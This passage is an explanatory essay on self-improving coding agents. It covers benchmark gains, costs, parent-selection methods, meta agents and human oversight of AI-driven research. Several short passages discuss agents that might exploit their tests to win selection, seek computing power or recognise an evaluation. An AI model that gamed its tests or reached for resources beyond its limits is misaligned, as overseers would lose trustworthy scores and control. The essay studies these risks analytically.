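| Always builds on the best scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system raised performance on the entire Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had acquired more precise editing tools, and they made several attempts at a problem and then chose among them.

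The SWE-bench Verified results here and below need some caution. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. These flaws affect the scores both before and after self-modification, so they cast more doubt on the 50% as a measure of ability than on the rise from 20%.

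Some of the gains carried over to other models, but a change that is very valuable to one agent may be worth almost nothing to another. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold the system had developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its SWE-bench score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, a scaffold developed for OpenAI's o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

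#### What a run costs

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Only 51% of the new agents could still edit code, which an agent must do to make the next change. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing the 41 or so working agents cost roughly $14,400. Testing was therefore the largest expense, at about two-thirds of the total.

The version in which the starting agent made every edit cost about $10,000 and gained 19 percentage points, or about $530 a point. The full system cost $12,000 more and gained 11 more points, or about $1,090 for each extra point. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is better than one that stagnates, even if it costs more. Whether the extra points are worth the money depends on how much the better agent will be used, which the system does not take into account.

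### Scoring an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. They measured an agent's long-term potential by the highest average score that any of its descendants reached, then calculated how closely this potential correlated with the measures that three systems use to choose parents. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure predicted potential perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship.

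| System and measure | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving Coding Agent: own score | 0.44 (0.44) | 0.27 (0.27) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: own score | 0.29 (0.41) | 0.38 (0.36) |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: results of the whole family | 0.78 (0.51) | 0.63 (0.87) |

The main figures give more weight to predictions based on more tests, and those in brackets weight all predictions equally. A correlation of 0.29 means that present performance accounts for about 8% of the variation in later improvement, while 0.78 corresponds to about 61%.

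Wang and colleagues conclude that a high-scoring agent can have disappointing descendants and a mediocre one can have strong ones. Part of this mismatch may be measurement error. If an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so the score would predict its descendants' performance imperfectly even if coding ability and the ability to improve were the same. Pooling the results of a whole family reduces this error. The correlations do not show how much of the advantage of pooling comes from better measurement and how much from a real difference between the two abilities.

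The Huxley-Gödel Machine groups each agent with all its descendants into a *clade*, a term borrowed from biology, and adds up the clade's successes and failures across all tests. Suppose agent A solves 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solve 10 of 40, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 26 of 40. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade has solved 60% of its tasks and A's only 32%, so the system is more likely to modify B next.

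The system chooses by *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, it draws a random number from a probability distribution based on the record of the agent's clade, then modifies the agent with the highest number. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen even if its average is low. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so the system explores early and later concentrates on the strongest candidates. For a clade with five successes and five failures, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points at the start of a run and under 5 once nine-tenths of the budget is used.

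It also decides when to create another agent and when to test those it has. It creates one whenever

*N*^0.6 ≥ the number of agents,

where *N* is the number of tests so far. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800, so the average number of tests per agent rises from about six to nearly 15. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives about 60 tests to every working agent on SWE-bench, however poor it looks. By testing one task at a time, the newer system can drop a weak agent early.

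On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both started at 40% and had 800 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% in 517 hours of processor time, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3% in 1,231 hours. The difference in scores is only two tasks, so the time saved is much stronger evidence for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it reached 30.5% in about a seventh of the time the Darwin Gödel Machine took to reach 27.1%.

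A system can score an agent by its descendants' results only after creating and testing those descendants. A new agent has none, so the only evidence of its potential is its own first few tests. The method is therefore better for choosing which line of changes to continue than for predicting whether an untried change is worth making.

### Choosing a change before testing it

A system could save resources by rejecting weak proposals before it tests them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) trained a simple formula to do this. The formula scores a proposed edit using the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the edit's text. At each step, the system generates eight proposals and builds only the one with the highest score.

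Training the formula first required making and testing 96 edits. Including tests of the parents, this used 86% of the budget on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, and 83% on Polyglot, which left enough for only 24 steps. A version of the Huxley-Gödel method with the same number of tests could take 176 steps on HumanEval+ and 144 on Polyglot.

| Model and tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel selection | Edits scored in advance |
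|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The formula's predictions correlated only weakly with the measured results, with rank correlations between 0.18 and 0.34, but they are still useful for choosing among eight proposals. If quality is roughly normally distributed and the correlation is 0.3, the proposal with the highest predicted score is on average about 0.4 standard deviations better than one picked at random.

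This is modest evidence that prediction is worth the budget it uses. The largest advantage on HumanEval+ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7, so it could be due to chance. Darzi and colleagues also made their version of the Huxley-Gödel method test every new agent on the full set of 48 or 64 tasks, so it could not abandon weak agents early. Still, their results show that an agent can spend most of its budget learning to judge changes and do about as well as one that tries more of them. The budget spent on learning would also matter less if the agent could keep using the same formula over a longer run.

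A system can also get more from each test by proposing better changes. The Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines base each change on a single failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel method of choosing a parent but sometimes shows the parent two records, either from the same agent on two tasks or from two agents on the same task. The system has already stored these records, so comparing them needs no extra tests.

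In one mathematical model, an agent is a list of features that are each right or wrong, and a task tests several features at once. Suppose 10% of an agent's features are wrong and each task needs five features to be right. The agent then solves about 59% of tasks, and when it fails one, on average about a quarter of the five features are wrong. If two failures have the same cause and the tasks share only two features, at least one of those two must be wrong, so an edit to one of them chosen at random has at least an even chance of targeting a wrong feature.

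Two failures may also have unrelated causes, in which case looking for a common one would mislead the agent. Liu and colleagues' simulations assume how much the comparisons help, so they can't show that real comparisons do. Their benchmark results are stronger evidence. Changing only the scaffold raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, which suggests that early systems were far from exhausting the gains available from scaffold changes.

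### Improving the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns a failure into a proposed change, and the system can't alter that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes it editable. Its system combines a *task agent*, which does the work, with a *meta agent*, which modifies both the task agent and itself. The meta agent has access to the archive, past test results and the number of iterations remaining.

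This matters most when the task is not programming, because an agent that gets better at judging research papers, for example, may not get better at editing code. In 100 iterations, the system learned to predict whether conferences had accepted papers, reaching 71% accuracy on new examples. The first agent scored zero only because it did not give its answers in the required format. When the researchers prevented the meta agent from changing, the median final score was still zero.

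The meta agent had added tools that helped it choose later changes. One recorded scores across generations and compared the average of the latest five with that of the previous five. Another kept notes on what had worked. In one note, the agent recorded that a change had made the reviewer accept almost everything, and planned to combine the strengths of two earlier versions. Such tools do little to improve task performance directly, but they make later steps more productive, like the testing tool in the earlier example.

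The researchers then moved agents developed on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. They kept each meta agent fixed for 50 iterations and measured how much the task agent improved.

| What the researchers transferred | Median improvement after 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
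| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the better improver, which brought results sooner but did not clearly raise the final level. When Zhang, Zhao and colleagues let the whole system keep changing for 200 iterations, transferred agents scored 0.64 and agents that started from scratch scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The transferred agents' advantage also looks smaller when the earlier runs that produced them are counted. Those runs lasted 100 iterations, so the transferred agents took up to 150 in total to reach 0.63, while the others came close to that in 200. If mathematics grading were the only goal, working on other tasks first would have reduced the total iterations modestly at most. It would be more worthwhile if the agent also needed to review papers and design robot rewards, or had many further tasks to learn. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues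 say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### What the systems do not weigh

These systems all compare possible changes with one another, but none compares the best change with stopping and using the same resources for something else. A person sets the number of iterations or tests, and the system runs until it reaches that number.

Wang and colleagues analyze a version of the Gödel machine in which only the final agent's performance counts, whereas the original counts rewards throughout its life. They also assume that proofs consume none of the budget and that every modification uses one unit of it. They prove that, under these assumptions, perfect knowledge of how well each agent's descendants would do is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices.

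Under these assumptions, the work an agent gives up while improving itself doesn't count. In the basic example, where that work does count, the five-day step is worth taking only if more than 55 days remain. If only the agent's ability on the last day matters, the same step is worth taking with six days left.

A user of the Darwin Gödel Machine would have to work out whether its gains are worth the cost, because the system doesn't. Suppose each solved task is worth $50 and the SWE-bench gains carry over to the user's work. The full system solves 30 more tasks in every 100 attempts than the starting agent, which is worth $15 an attempt, so it recovers its $22,000 cost after about 1,470 attempts. The cheaper version, in which the starting agent makes every edit, needs about 1,050. A user with 1,200 tasks would therefore recover the cost of only the cheaper version. The full system is the better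 choice only above about 2,180 tasks.

These figures exclude the cost of running the improved agents, which is higher than the starting agent's. If each attempt with the full system's best agent cost $5 more, the system would need 2,200 attempts to recover its cost. But many users can copy the same scaffold, so an expensive search may be worthwhile for a company even if no single user could justify it.

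The systems also have few ways to gain resources or power. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues run agents in isolated environments with no general access to outside networks and with limits on time, memory and computing. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also use isolated environments and strict time limits. These precautions are sensible for code that modifies itself, but they prevent us from inferring whether an agent would prefer to seek more computing power from its failure to do so in these experiments.

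These systems don't weigh the risk of goal drift when choosing a change. An agent stays in the archive if it works, and its chance of producing offspring depends on its test score. Agents can't change the tests or the method of choosing parents, so people keep the overall objective fixed even if individual agents change. This guards against goal drift only as far as the tests measure what people want. An agent that learned to exploit the tests would score well and be more likely to produce offspring.

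Some agents improve themselves while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, *Live-SWE-agent*, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while solving a software problem. This is closer to the choice in the sceptical proposal, because building a tool takes time away from the problem. If the tool lasts only until the problem is solved, it has to save at least as much time on that task as it took to build. However, such an agent still has an assigned task, and its developers designed it to look for improvements along the way.

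### Who decides in a laboratory

AI companies face a tradeoff that these experiments leave out, because computing power used to serve customers can't also be used to test ideas or train the next model. But people make these decisions, and they judge the results by the company's goals. A company that invests heavily in better models shows that its managers expect improvement to be worthwhile for the company, but it may not be worthwhile for an AI with other goals.

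Anthropic has published several self-reported measures of how much AI contributes to this work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), it says that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure doesn't measure how much Claude decides what the code should do, because an engineer can choose every project and still have Claude write most of the code.

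In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Leading a project probably involves many choices about what to try next, but it doesn't require Claude to decide whether making a better AI is the best use of its time.

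Claude could also do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. If the 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, progress would be about 35% faster. On the same assumption, Claude would have to do half the work to double the pace. This is only a rough guide, because Claude may also speed up projects that people lead. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, finds no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, which is compatible with the rapid rise in Claude's share.

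Some researchers want people to keep making these decisions as AI becomes more capable. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI that does research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would jointly choose problems, design experiments and examine the results. Weston and Foerster argue that this would be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement, because people and AI have different strengths and people could correct the direction at each stage.

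The argument that joint decisions between people and AI are safer is more convincing than the argument that they are faster. Joint decisions give people more chances to reject a harmful change, but they take people's time, and that delay holds back progress more as AI gets faster. Weston and Foerster argue that joint decisions are faster because AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. They offer no experiment comparing joint decisions with AI deciding alone, and they expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas. As that happens, a company that cared mainly about speed might have less reason to involve people, even though their supervision would matter most then.

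#### Testing the agent's own choice

Neither the research systems nor the laboratory figures show what an AI would do if it could decide for itself. A direct test would give an agent one budget to divide between doing paid tasks, buying computing power and improving its own scaffold. Its instructions would be to maximise total output, with no mention of self-improvement as a goal.

In the basic example, an agent that weighed the alternatives would refuse the five-day step with 50 days left. With 60 days left, it would take the step unless it could do better by buying computing power. An agent that took the step in both cases would be ignoring the time available, perhaps because its training had made self-improvement a habit, while one that always refused would miss a worthwhile gain. Researchers could then vary how long the improvement takes and how much it helps, and withhold these figures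 in some trials to see whether the agent could estimate them.

The small language models Li and colleagues tested would probably have done badly, since most barely responded to the price of an improvement or the number of rounds left. More capable models might do much better, but they would also be more likely to recognise the test. Researchers would therefore need to check that the models made similar choices in ordinary work, where the improvement was only one of many options.
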